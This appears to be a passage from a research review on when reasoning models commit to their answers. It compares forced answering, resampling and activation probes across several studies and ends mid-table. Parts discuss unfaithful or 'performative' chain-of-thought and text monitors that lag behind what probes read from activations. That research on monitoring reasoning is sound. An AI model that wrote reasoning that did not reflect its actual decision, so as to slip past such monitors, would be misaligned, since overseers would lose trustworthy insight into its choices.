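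Jacopin directly tested whether the commitment could be reversed, and the revised paper still calls it irrevocable. The test injected "around" at the last token of the prompt from layer 22 of Gemma to the top layer, then added a feature for "back" in the last three layers, at up to twice the strength. The probability of "around" rose slightly, from 0.457 to 0.509, while "back" stayed below 0.00002. But "around" was Jacopin's choice, not the model's, and the test kept adding it in the same layers where "back" was supposed to displace it. The injection had already overridden the model's own preference for an "-out" rhyme. The paper also doesn't report whether adding "back" in those three layers would have changed a run with no other intervention. If it would not, the test only shows that the "back" injection was weak.

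The paper's other evidence comes from factual recall in Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers. Replacing the state at the subject's name changed the answer in 22.5% of cases in the first four layers, 17.6% in the third group of four, and none of 596 cases in the last group. Jacopin interprets this as a decision that is irrevocable by layer 12. A simpler explanation is that the model had already copied the information it needed from the name to the last position, so a patch at the last position could still change the answer.

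The token-by-token resampling used by Bigelow and colleagues could measure how firmly the model chooses its rhyme word without steering. Lindsey and colleagues already sampled the second line 500 times in each of their steering experiments. Sampling it without steering, first from the line break and then after each word, would show when "rabbit" became nearly certain. That might happen at the line break, or only after the model had written "starving".

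## When the answer settles during written reasoning

A reasoning trace can run to thousands of tokens, whereas in a couplet only a few words separate a possible choice from its result. Resampling the rest of a trace after every sentence quickly takes a lot of compute. Most researchers who want to know when an answer settles therefore use forced answering, which needs only a few extra tokens each time the trace is cut off.

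### Cutting the trace and demanding an answer

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced this method, which they called early answering, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They used it to test whether models reason "post hoc", writing out an argument for a conclusion that is already in place. Their example is the question "5! equals what?". The model writes that 5! is 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5, then that the product is 120, and then gives 120 as its answer. The researcher deletes everything after the first sentence and asks for the answer. If the model already gives 120, it did not need the second sentence. Lanham and colleagues cut each reasoning trace off after every sentence in turn and recorded how often the early answer matched the one given after the full trace.

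The models relied heavily on the trace on some tasks and mostly ignored it on others. Lanham and colleagues found less faithful reasoning in larger models on most tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) suggests that this trend may also arise because larger models hold in their weights what the reasoning would otherwise have supplied. An answer that stays the same wherever the reasoning is cut may therefore show only that the question was easy for that model.

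Current versions adapt the procedure to models that reason inside a marked block:

1. The model writes its full trace and its answer.
2. The researcher keeps the prompt and the first *i* sentences of the trace and deletes the rest.
3. The researcher inserts the marker that normally ends the reasoning, followed by the opening of an answer, such as "Therefore, the final answer is".
4. The model completes the answer. The researcher records either the completed text or the probabilities of the permitted options.
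5. The researcher repeats this for every *i*, starting at zero, where the model has no reasoning to draw on.

The result is a series of answers A₀, A₁, …, Aₙ. For the song request, the end marker alone would be enough, because the next token shows whether Qwen3-4B starts a call to `set_volume` or a sentence.

### One jump and a long tail

Scalena and colleagues applied the procedure to gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-4-26B. They tested the models on competition mathematics problems (MATH-500 and the harder AIME 2025), logic puzzles, and graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond). Their commitment boundary is the sentence where confidence rises most. They dropped all traces with small gains in confidence and all traces where the model already answered correctly without reasoning, so their results describe only questions on which the trace made a difference.

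In the MATH-500 traces of gpt-oss-20b, confidence after a given sentence was usually close either to its level without reasoning or to its level after the full trace. The point where confidence shifted from the first level to the second depended mainly on the model family. Gemma often reached it after 13 to 23% of the trace's tokens, while gpt-oss-20b reached it after 43 to 68%.

Many traces went straight from no confident answer to the final one. Others passed through wrong guesses, which gpt-oss-20b held with an average probability of 0.69 before dropping them. The traces with wrong guesses were more than twice as long as the direct ones, at 688 tokens against 306. When the model attempted the same problem again, it mostly made the same wrong guesses at similar points. This supports the method, because guesses caused only by the interruption would probably not repeat so regularly. Words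 like "wait" and "check" were about as common after the boundary as before it, so a reader can't use them to tell whether the model is still changing its answer.

Scalena and colleagues also changed some of the numbers in the text either before or after the boundary, by up to 5 in either direction, and then forced the model to answer. They ran this test only with gpt-oss-20b on AIME 2025. With 20% of the numbers changed, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs when the changes came before the boundary and 95% when they came after it. With 50% changed, the figures were 27% and 72%.

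The comparison is uneven because damaging the earlier part also involved removing everything after the boundary, while damaging the later part left the earlier part intact. In the first case, no intact later sentence could restore the answer. The boundary sentence may also often state the answer, in which case some of the changed numbers were the answer itself. A fairer test would damage the earlier part and leave the rest of the trace in place.

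The 72% also fits poorly with the paper's term for the later steps, "epiphenomenal", which means having no effect. Changing the numbers in the later text altered 28% of the forced answers, which could not have happened if that text had no influence. The model evidently reads the later text, which normally agrees with what came before.

### Easy questions and hard ones

Scalena and colleagues left out questions that the model could answer without reasoning, where a trace is most likely to be unnecessary. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) included such questions. It tested DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and gpt-oss-120b on two sets of four-option questions. MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU exam questions, mostly requires recall, while GPQA-Diamond often requires several steps of reasoning.

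They compared three ways of predicting the final letter from an unfinished trace. The first was forced answering, and the second was a probe that combines the activations at all tokens so far. The third was a text monitor, in which another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the trace up to that point and predicted the final letter, or replied "N/A" if the text gave no clear sign.

On the easy questions, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the beginning of the trace, and the monitor caught up only later. On the hard questions, all three started with much lower accuracy and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" to the extent that the monitor lags behind the other two. To measure this, they divided the traces into steps of 5% and averaged the difference between the slopes of the accuracy curves. A value near zero means both readouts gain accuracy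 at the same pace.

| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, easy | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, hard | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120b, easy | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss-120b, hard | 0.227 | 0.185 |

DeepSeek-R1 shows a very clear contrast between easy and hard questions. For gpt-oss-120b, the mismatch on hard questions is still about half that on easy ones, so "genuine reasoning on hard questions" describes DeepSeek-R1 much better than gpt-oss-120b.

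The monitor's instructions also explain part of the lag. It was told not to solve the question itself, to treat a neutral discussion of the options as no evidence, and to prefer "N/A" to an early guess. A monitor that was free to answer an easy exam question would often have predicted DeepSeek-R1's letter at once, because both models would get it right. The lag measures how long a trace continues without a stated answer, which can happen without any concealment. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater*, a companion article, likewise uses "performative" for a mismatch between text and internal state, without implying deception.

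Two of DeepSeek-R1's traces show how much the timing can vary. Asked what "New World Order" meant, the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, although the probe's confidence in the final answer was already above 90% before the reasoning began. Asked what a line of code prints in Python 3, the model first favoured the answer that would be right in Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90%. At step 38, the model wrote about the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another option.

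The first pattern is common on easy questions. In 215 of 522 traces, the probe stayed at 90% or more throughout. In these traces, the model backtracked, reconsidered or announced a sudden realisation about half as often per step as in the others, where the answer was less certain. However, Boppana and colleagues could not consistently match individual changes of mind in the text to shifts in the probe within the surrounding ten steps.

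### How often the forced answer switches

In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) counted how many times the forced answer changes along each trace. In their main results, which are for Qwen3-4B, the forced answer changes in only 32% of queries, and the model writes an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. These figures differ greatly between tasks.

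| Task for Qwen3-4B | Traces with no switch | Switches per trace | Switches after smoothing | Tokens after the last switch, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 58.6% | 3.59 | 0.61 | 43.1% |
| Numeric answer | 19.4% | 7.15 | 1.64 | 51.8% |
| Writing a search query | 53.5% | 0.85 | 0.41 | 44.7% |
| Choosing a tool | 97.7% | 0.21 | 0.02 | 56.6% |

The paper's title fits tool choice, where the model's choice without reasoning is nearly always its final choice, but not numeric answers, which change at least once in four out of five traces. This may be an undercount, because Datta and colleagues recorded only the most probable next token for these problems. In an example that Scalena and colleagues give from Qwen3-14B, the answers 49, 406 and 420 all begin with the token "4", so the first token alone would not reveal a switch among them. Scalena and colleagues discarded such traces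 for that reason.

Smoothing counts a new answer only once the model has given it after each of several consecutive sentences. Datta and colleagues argue that a brief flip reflects local instability, so they smooth the answers, which removes most of the switches and moves the last one earlier in many traces. The 760-token figure matches the smoothed series, while the unsmoothed averages for the four tasks come to about 550. If brief flips are side effects of cutting the trace in an awkward place, smoothing gives the better estimate. But a developer who stopped the model at one of those places would get the flipped answer.

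The tool-selection result is the closest to the song request, but it doesn't cover the choice that matters in that request, which is whether to call a tool at all. The model had to select exactly one tool from a fixed set, so it could not decline and reply in words. A model could settle on `set_volume` as the best available tool from the first token and still need the trace to determine that it should call none.

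### Sharp or gradual?

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) found that agreement with the final answer rose gradually as the model saw more of the trace. Boppana and colleagues' curves for hard questions also rise gradually. In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) found the same for Qwen3-14B on MMLU-Pro, a harder exam with up to ten options. The model's accuracy rose from 50.4% without reasoning to 60.0% after 512 tokens, 70.8% after 2,048 and 76.6% after 8,192. Scalena and colleagues, by contrast, describe a sudden jump.

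Both can be true, because the gradual curves are averages over many questions. Suppose that in every trace the probability of the final answer leaps from 0.25 to 1 at a single sentence, and that this sentence is equally likely to fall anywhere. At a fraction *t* of the way through, a share *t* of the traces have made the leap, so the average is

0.25 + 0.75*t*

This is a straight line, even though no single trace changes gradually. Only individual traces can show whether the jump is real, and for gpt-oss-20b on mathematics it looks real. If each sentence added a small, constant amount to the log-odds of the answer, the largest rise in probability would be only slightly bigger than the second largest. Scalena and colleagues found a much higher ratio of 4.6 between the two.

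Their selection does favour traces with a large total rise. Datta and colleagues counted many switches on numeric problems, which shows that a sharp final jump may follow a long, unsettled path with several earlier jumps.

### Difficulty or model family?

Boppana and colleagues attribute early settling mainly to easy questions, while Scalena and colleagues find that the model family matters more. Much of this disagreement comes from which traces each group kept. Removing every question that the model gets right without reasoning leaves questions that differ much less in difficulty, so differences between models stand out more.

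They also measure different quantities. Scalena and colleagues report the boundary as a share of the trace, so it depends on how much the model writes after settling. If two models settle at token 300, and one stops at token 600 while the other keeps checking until token 2,000, their boundaries fall at 50% and 15%. Gemma's early boundary may therefore reflect long checking as much as a quick decision.

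In Datta and colleagues' data, whether a trace changes the answer seems to depend mainly on the task. The share of traces without a switch ranges from 19% to 98% across tasks for Qwen3-4B, but only from 50% to 68% across model settings for multiple choice. Model size also has an effect, apparently because it changes how difficult a question is for the model. Among DeepSeek-R1 and the smaller models derived from it, Boppana and colleagues could generally decode the answer to an easy question earlier in larger models, though those with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters differed little. The smallest model may have to work out an answer that the largest can recall from memory.

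### When forcing misses an answer the model will reach

Forced answering can also make an answer look unsettled when the outcome is close to certain, as in the earlier example of a model that can multiply two numbers only by writing out the steps. In *The Detection–Extraction Gap*, Wang and Zhu (2026) measured how often this happens. They cut traces after 10% of their length. From each cut, they forced an answer and, separately, let the model continue freely eight times and counted how many continuations ended in the correct answer.

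For Qwen3-32B in thinking mode on MATH-500, 70% of the problems had at least six of the eight continuations correct, but only 34% of forced answers were correct. On 208 of the 500 problems, free continuation succeeded but the forced answer was wrong. The corresponding rates for gpt-oss-120b were 92% and 22%.

The wrong answers often came from part of the right calculation. Asked for 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100, which is −50, the model gave 50 when forced to answer, and it still did so 80% of the way through the trace. Another problem was to apply 2ˣ four times, starting from 1, and then take the square root, which gives 256. The forced answer was 4, the value after two applications. For both problems, all eight free continuations were correct.

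Wang and Zhu relate the gap to how far forcing shifts the model's answers. If *a*\* is the correct answer, then

P_free(*a*\*) − P_forced(*a*\*) ≤ d(P_free, P_forced)

where d, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two procedures give to any set of answers. The inequality follows directly from the definition of d and holds for any two procedures. It shows that a gap of 50 points requires forcing to change the distribution of answers by at least that much. It does not explain the change.

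Wang and Zhu explain this by saying that the model "knows" the answer before it can say it. But the free continuations also include the remaining 90% of the reasoning. Their success shows that the model can solve the problem, which doesn't necessarily mean that its state after 10% already holds the solution. Wang and Zhu's own control suggests the same, since sampling from scratch on MATH-500 scored only 1.4 points below continuing from the 10% cut. The model may not have needed the prefix, which would also explain why replacing 30% of the prefix with random tokens lowered success by only 2.8 points. Wang and Zhu instead take that small drop as a sign that the answer is deeply embedded.

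The prefix seems to matter more on GPQA-Diamond, where a majority vote over eight traces from scratch scored 14 to 20 points below Wang and Zhu's method. That result is odd because a vote over eight complete traces should score at least about as well as a single trace, and single traces nearly matched their method.

The experiment measures the gap between resampling and forced answering, which were distinguished earlier. For arithmetic, the two methods can differ by most of the trace on when the same answer settles.

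### Objections to the method

Models seldom stop in the middle of a calculation on their own, so cutting off their reasoning there puts them in an unusual situation. Boppana and colleagues found a clear symptom of this in the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models derived from DeepSeek-R1. On easy questions, forced answers became *less* accurate in the second half of the trace. They suggest that a model forced to answer may rely too heavily on whatever calculation is in progress, which would fit the fragments that Wang and Zhu collected.

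Carlon and colleagues used the gpt-oss models' reasoning-effort setting to compare interrupted reasoning with finished reasoning of the same length. Answers from completed low- or medium-effort traces were 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate than answers forced from high-effort traces cut at the same length. Most of the advantage at 512 tokens came from traces that had already finished. A forced answer therefore understates what a model could do with that many tokens if it had been working toward a conclusion within that limit.

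The same experiments include good evidence that forced answers are informative. When Carlon and colleagues forced an answer after a completed trace, it matched the model's own answer in at least 98.3% of cases. When they swapped in a trace from a different question, accuracy fell by about 18 points in both models tested, so the forced answers drew on the reasoning about that question. Carlon and colleagues conclude that such readouts show which answer is available at a given point, but not when the model decided.

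#### The marker that does not end the reasoning

Step 3 of the procedure assumes that the end marker switches the model from reasoning to answering. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning* by inserting the marker partway through a trace and letting the model continue freely. Sometimes the model kept reasoning, even writing "Wait", and later wrote a second end marker. This happened in under 3% of runs for Qwen3-14B, but in 16 to 28% for a 14-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1 and 23 to 34% for QwQ-32B, depending on the rule for choosing the stopping point.

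On MATH-500, the DeepSeek offshoot never wrote a second marker when it had ended its reasoning by itself. When the cut removed more than 90% of the reasoning, it wrote one in about 40% of runs. Across the benchmarks, the more reasoning the cut removed, the more the model tended to write before the second marker.

This is less of a problem for the studies of when answers settle than for methods that stop a trace to save tokens. Boppana and colleagues read a single token after opening the answer, and Scalena and colleagues allow at most 64, which leaves little room for further reasoning. It still means that the inserted marker may not put the model into its normal answering state, so the forced answer may come before the model has finished reasoning.

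#### The last word

A forced answer may also depend less on the reasoning in the prefix than on whether the prefix already names an answer. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave models worked solutions to school mathematics problems and damaged different parts of them. With Qwen2.5-3B, errors in the final third cut accuracy from 97% to 21%, while errors in the first two thirds barely changed it. Most of that drop seems to have come from the solutions' closing line, such as "The answer is 24", rather than from the reasoning near the end. When Garcia removed only that line, the same damage to the final third lowered accuracy by just 4 points.

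Garcia then tested cases where either the reasoning or the closing line was wrong, but not both. Qwen3-8B answered 98.7% of problems correctly when only the reasoning was wrong. When only the closing line was wrong, it answered 35.3% correctly and repeated the closing line's wrong number in the other 64.7%. Larger models followed the closing line less often. In separate tests of correct reasoning with a wrong closing line, Qwen2.5-7B followed the wrong line every time, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 did so in 30% of cases, and Qwen2.5-32B did so in 1%.

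With forced answering, a jump in confidence may therefore mark the sentence where the answer first appears in the trace. Suppose the model writes "so the total is 70" in sentence 12 and then checks this for twenty sentences. Every forced answer from sentence 12 onwards could be a copy of that 70. The model may still have been ready to revise the answer, or it may have had the answer before sentence 12. Removing the stated answer from each prefix before forcing would help distinguish these cases.

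The confound probably does not explain all the results. For Boppana and colleagues' easy questions, forced answers were accurate before the trace had stated any answer to copy. Garcia's test also used solutions written in advance, and a model may treat its own unfinished trace differently. The risk is greatest for smaller models and for mathematics, where an intermediate sentence can contain the complete answer.

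### Stopping a trace early

A developer could save money by ending the trace once the answer has settled. Stopping early also tests the evidence on settling, because accuracy falls if the estimate is wrong. Boppana and colleagues stopped the trace once their probe reached a chosen confidence and took the probe's prediction as the answer. Goodfire reports the following results for a 95% confidence threshold.

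| Model and questions | Tokens saved | Share of normal accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, easy | 67.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, hard | 33.4% | 100.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b, easy | 61.3% | 94.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b, hard | 26.1% | 98.2% |

The number of tokens saved depends on the threshold. The paper's summary reports savings of up to 80% on easy questions and 30% on hard ones. With a threshold of 80%, DeepSeek-R1 saves half its tokens on the hard questions while keeping 97% of its accuracy. On the easy questions, skipping the reasoning entirely would presumably achieve much of the saving, since the probe was often confident before the trace began.

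Scalena and colleagues trained a probe to detect when the model had reached its final answer. On MATH-500, stopping gpt-oss-20b at the probe's first signal saved 39% of the tokens but kept only 89% of the normal accuracy. Waiting for five signals in a row saved 26% of the tokens and kept 98% of the accuracy. On the logic puzzles, stopping with the probe saved only 6% of the tokens and lowered accuracy from 97% to 86%. Datta and colleagues got better results with Qwen3-4B, saving 500 tokens per query with an accuracy loss of under 2%.

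These losses occur because a stopping rule has no access to the rest of the trace. In the Python example, stopping at 90% confidence would have ended the trace before the model identified which version the question was about.

Wang and Zhu avoid forcing by stopping the main trace once enough free continuations agree and returning the majority answer. This shortened the main trace by 70 to 78% and raised accuracy by 1 to 5 points on MATH-500. But the model also has to write the continuations, so the total number of tokens is three to five times that of a normal trace. The method still saves waiting time if the continuations run in parallel.

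### Steps that leave the answer unchanged

By definition, no step after the last switch changes the forced answer. Those steps may still be useful, for instance by keeping the answer from switching again.

A model that works out 70 and then checks it will usually find nothing wrong, so its forced answer stays at 70 throughout the check. If the calculation had contained a slip, the same check might have changed the answer, and the trace would then count as one that settled late. Sorting traces by when their answer last changed therefore separates the checks that corrected an error from those that found none, which makes checking look useless.

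Koh and colleagues observed models continuing to reason after an inserted marker, and their results suggest that this extra reasoning can improve accuracy. They added a constant to the marker's attention scores so that the models attended to it more, which largely stopped the resumed reasoning. Accuracy then fell from 91.9% to 79.8% among the 99 MATH-500 runs that had previously resumed, and from 84.1% to 68.2% among 44 such runs on easier school problems. It did not change on two smaller sets of competition problems, but those included only 17 such runs in total.

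Reasoning that continues after an answer has apparently settled can also make the outcome worse. Wang and Zhu examined 29 problems that Qwen3-8B got right when stopped early but wrong when it completed its reasoning. In each full trace, the model first reached the correct answer and then replaced it with a wrong one.

Scalena and colleagues warn against concluding that the reasoning after the answer settles is useless. They measure only the answer the model gives when forced to answer, and the later steps might adjust its confidence or help it handle a follow-up question. The answer is also often only part of an action. When Qwen3-4B declines to play "baby Shark", the choice to reply in words might settle at the sentence noting that `set_volume` cannot play music, while the offer to adjust the volume instead comes from a later sentence. A readout that records only "call" or "reply" would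 miss that later sentence's effect.

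## What a probe for the final answer may be reading instead

A probe may recover the final answer from a model's activations halfway through a trace even if the model has not yet decided. Suppose a probe on Qwen3-4B predicts a call to `set_volume` at that point. The model may be about to write the tool's name, if only to dismiss it. The request may contain the word "volume", which usually leads to a call. Or the activations may contain information that favours a call while the model's output scores favour a reply. The probe could be accurate on most requests in all three cases, so its accuracy alone does not show that the model has decided.

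### The word about to be written

When a model weighs several options in its reasoning, it names them, and its state just before each name has to contain whatever it needs to write that name. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, compared the strength of this signal with that of the signal for the final answer. Their main task, DecisionDepth, is synthetic. The model reasons its way to one of several candidates, and no surface feature marks the correct one. Qwen3.5-4B solved 98.7% of the problems when it wrote out its reasoning.

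In each correct run, they located the first mention of a wrong candidate and kept the run only if the right candidate had not yet appeared in the trace. They then trained two probes of the same design on the activations at the token just before that mention. One predicted the candidate about to be named and the other predicted the final answer. Because the next candidate is always wrong in these runs, no single prediction can be right for both targets.

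| Model and task | Next candidate (chance) | Final answer (chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, DecisionDepth | 96.6% (23.4%) | 22.1% (18.6%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DecisionDepth | 86.7% (24.4%) | 24.0% (19.2%) |
| Qwen3.5-4B, logical deduction | 70.5% (21.1%) | 16.6% (17.3%) |

The chance levels differ because a probe that had only learned to avoid the right answer would choose among K − 1 candidates instead of K. Han and colleagues subtract each target's own chance level and call the difference the emission gap:

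gap = (Acc_next − mean of 1/(K − 1)) − (Acc_final − mean of 1/K)

For Qwen3.5-4B on DecisionDepth, the gap is (0.966 − 0.234) − (0.221 − 0.186), or about 0.70. It also appeared before the last layer, where the state has to predict the next token. From layer 20 of 32 onwards, the probe for the next candidate was right more than 90% of the time, while the probe for the final answer never rose clearly above chance. The logical deduction result is weaker evidence, because some of its positions come after the answer has appeared in the trace.

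The probe could reliably predict the final answer only when the model was about to write it. Its accuracy was 18.2% sixteen tokens before the answer's first mention in the conclusion, 39.3% four tokens before, and 85.7% one token before, then fell to 38.9% two tokens after. A researcher who sampled only the token just before that mention could mistake the probe's high accuracy for evidence of a settled decision.

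However, the probe for the final answer failed in this experiment rather than reading a wrong candidate as the answer. It should fail if the model has not yet worked out the answer. Llama-3.1-8B scored at chance on DecisionDepth when it answered without reasoning, so there was probably no early decision to find. The early readings reported by Boppana and colleagues and by Scalena and colleagues come from other tasks, and Han and colleagues do not claim to have explained them.

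#### The opposite order on exam questions

Han and colleagues then ran a similar comparison on Qwen3-8B with thinking enabled, using MMLU exam questions and probes that combine activations from the whole trace so far. At layer 22, the probe for the next option mentioned beat a baseline of always guessing the most common letter by 23.0 points, and the probe for the final answer beat that baseline by 62.8.

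The next word cannot explain that second figure, because the final-answer probe was already 40.2 points above its baseline at positions before the trace had referred to any option by letter. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer only 11.5%, so it was following the model's choice. The two gains are not quite comparable, though, because the final answer stays the same throughout a trace, while the next mention keeps changing and is therefore harder to predict.

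The model, task, token positions and type of probe all changed between the two experiments. Han and colleagues tried to separate these effects by testing each of two models on both tasks, but under the new set-up the probes for the next candidate did not train reliably on DecisionDepth. In an exploratory analysis designed after a training check failed, they found that the final answer was again easier to read for Qwen3.5-4B on the exam questions, by 35.6 points at layer 19. If this holds up, the choice of model cannot be the whole explanation, since Qwen3.5-4B shows both orders. The task is a plausible cause, because a model can recall many exam answers directly but has to work out a DecisionDepth answer step by step.

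#### Causal tests that failed their own checks

Han and colleagues also tried to change the decoded signal by steering the state at layer 20 towards a different candidate. They first tested the method where the model writes its answer, because steering should be most likely to work there. Steering there changed none of 400 answers, so they drew no conclusion from the experiment.

Next, they copied the whole state from just before a mention of one candidate to just before a mention of another in the same trace. The model then wrote the donor's candidate in 70.0% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the donor state came from a random position. The final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% with no intervention. This seems to show that naming a candidate and choosing it are separate, but the test was exploratory and didn't set in advance how small an effect on the answer would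 count as none. Copying the state that precedes a word is also almost bound to produce that word.

#### Words already in the text

Nearby words can also mislead a readout. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The car has to be there, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs. Jo read its activations with an activation oracle, a language model other researchers had trained to answer questions about activations. Just before the recommendation, the oracle answered "walk" in 15 of 22 runs (68%), compared with 17% of the time on unrelated text.

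The reasoning in these runs often contains the word "walk", so Jo checked whether the oracle was just repeating it. The oracle answered "walk" in 2 of the 8 cases where the tokens fed to it included the word, and in 64 of the 102 where they did not, so simple copying doesn't explain the result. But the wider context had some influence, since the oracle answered "walk" in 12 of the 13 cases where "walk" but not "drive" appeared within 25 tokens. It also answered "walk" in five of the six runs where the model went on to recommend driving. Either those five readings were wrong or they picked up a leaning that did not determine what the model wrote next.

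### Difficulty and surface form

A probe can also succeed by detecting how hard a question is or what the text looks like. This is a serious problem for probes that predict whether an answer will be correct, because models get hard questions wrong more often. It is less of a problem for a probe that predicts which letter the model will choose, since difficulty alone does not favour C over B. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) adds that the model's late layers must encode refusal because refusing is the model's own decision, but they need not encode correctness, which also depends on the world. In that study, activations improved predictions of correctness by at most about three percentage points over the best baseline built from the prompt.

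The largest failure is reported in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026), an audit in which language models wrote the conclusion of a logical argument. It compared probes on the models' activations with a classifier that used only ten features of the visible answer, such as its length, format and completeness. Both were measured by AUROC, the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. For a model with 4 billion parameters, the classifier using visible features scored 0.947 under strict marking and 0.970 under lenient marking, while the probes scored 0.818 and 0.837.

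A probe may seem to predict correctness because the models tended to fail in obvious ways, by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions. Before the answer began, a baseline with four measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, beat every probe. Keyword marking counted 15.7% of answers as correct, while two strong language models acting as judges accepted only 5.5% under strict marking. Keyword marks depend partly on an answer's appearance, so a probe that picks up appearance will also seem to predict correctness. The activations may still contain information about correctness, but the usual experiment cannot demonstrate it.

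#### Holding the question fixed

Comparing two answers to the same question is one way to control for difficulty. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) did this on synthetic logic questions with Ouro-RLTT, a looped transformer with 2.6 billion parameters. The probe read the first 48 tokens of reasoning and predicted whether the eventual answer would be correct, using only runs that had not yet stated an answer.

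Adding the activations to a baseline of the model's token probabilities raised AUROC by 0.153. When the baseline also included features of the question, such as the depth of the proof, the gain was 0.053, with an interval that just included zero, though Kirin had also changed how the probe combined its inputs. But in 73 pairs of answers to the same question, one right and one wrong, the probe scored the right answer higher 74% of the time. The question's difficulty is the same for both answers in a pair, so it cannot explain that result.

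The probe may be picking up information that is already in the visible text. A language model that Kirin fine-tuned on the same 48 tokens ranked the pairs about as well as the probe, at 72%. In a larger set of pairs, the probe scored 76% when the wrong answer was going to appear earlier in the trace than the right one, but otherwise did no better than guessing (52%). It may therefore have detected that the model would soon state an answer, rather than which answer it had chosen.

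#### How strong the baseline has to be

Some probes do beat simple text baselines. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) used activations to predict whether models would solve mathematics problems. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the probe's AUROC was 0.84, compared with 0.64 for a classifier based on word frequencies and 0.61 for question length. The probes also predicted gpt-oss-20b's failures better than human difficulty ratings did, so they were not just measuring how hard people find the problems.

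A word-frequency baseline is easy to beat, however. In *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), a probe that predicts a model's sensitivity to shortcuts in physics problems beat a word-frequency classifier by 0.11, but it beat a baseline fitted to the uncertainty of the model's own output by only 0.033, which chance could explain.

The best example for actions is *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026), in which Qwen3-8B follows a group conversation and decides whether to speak or stay silent. Before the model reasoned, a probe predicted its decision with an AUROC of 0.664, barely better than the 0.631 of a text-only classifier. For a version fine-tuned to decide without reasoning, the probe scored 0.997 and the classifier 0.621. The first probe therefore adds little to the text-only baseline, while the second reads something that a simple text classifier misses.

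After the first model had reasoned, the probe's AUROC rose to 0.976, but by then the trace contained the model's written reasons for speaking or staying silent. A text baseline needs the trace up to the same token as the probe, or the probe may get credit for detecting a conclusion already in the text.

### Information the model stores but does not follow

A probe may also read information in the activations that the model's answer doesn't reflect. Villuri and colleagues found an extreme case when they asked Qwen3-0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. Their probe still distinguished valid from invalid conclusions on new types of argument, with an AUROC of 0.964.

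Information about whether the conclusion was valid had reached the model's output. The score for "yes" minus the score for "no" was always positive, but it tended to be higher for valid conclusions, with an AUROC of 0.887. For example, if the difference were about 6 for valid conclusions and 4 for invalid ones, the model would always answer "yes", but a cut-off at 5 would separate the two groups. Using other types of argument to set the cut-off raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. The probe had found accurate information about validity, but it would have been wrong to use it to date the model's decision, because the model answered "yes" whether or not the conclusion was valid.

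Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, gave Pythia-1.4B lists that paired names with tasks, followed by distracting text, and asked which task belonged to one of the names. The fully trained model was wrong on 272 of 400 trials. On 225 of these, a probe recovered the correct task, and in 147 of the 225 the model gave that task a probability below one in six, which is the chance of guessing it at random from the six tasks listed. Using a probe trained on the correct task to predict the model's answer would have pointed to a task the model was unlikely to choose.

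When a probe recovers an answer that the model does not give, the output scores may still contain that information. Ravulapalli and Chadha illustrate this with a label Z that is 0 or 1, and a model whose scores for the two options are 0 and Z − 2. The second score is always negative, so the model always picks the first option, but adding 2 to the second score gives Z exactly. When they trained one decoder on the final state and another on the output scores, they found that the state decoder did no better on the fully trained model's errors.

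#### Carries and answers in addition

Dalton trained probes to recover carries in addition, and they did about equally well on an Olmo-3 model after supervised fine-tuning and on the final version after reinforcement learning. Forced answers were much less stable along the reasoning trace. On 100 problems, the fine-tuned model was right 99% of the time with no reasoning, 19% when cut off two thirds of the way through its own trace, and 89% after the complete trace. Dalton calls this pattern U-shaped and concludes that being able to decode something early does not mean the model has committed to it.

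The two courses differ less clearly than that conclusion suggests. For the fine-tuned model, the accuracy of the probe for incoming carries also dipped in the middle, falling to 57% two thirds of the way through, no better than always guessing the more common value, before recovering to 67% at the answer. A carry is also only one part of the sum, and an answer forced in the middle of a column calculation may be only a partial result.

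A smaller test in the same paper is more convincing. Dalton took ten problems that both versions of the model answered correctly without reasoning, and gave each version a complete reasoning trace that ended in a wrong sum. The fine-tuned version repeated the wrong sum on all ten problems, and the final version did so on seven. In these cases, the correct answer was available at the start but did not determine the model's final answer.

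Dalton also shows that a failed probe is weak evidence that a model can't produce the answer. At the last prompt token, probes for the digits of the sum did worse than always guessing the most common digit, although the models could usually go on to write the correct sum. The models write the sum over several forward passes, so no single state has to contain all the digits in advance.

### Controls for a claim about timing

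No single control deals with all of these explanations. A claim that a model has decided by a given token needs at least five:

| Control | Procedure | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
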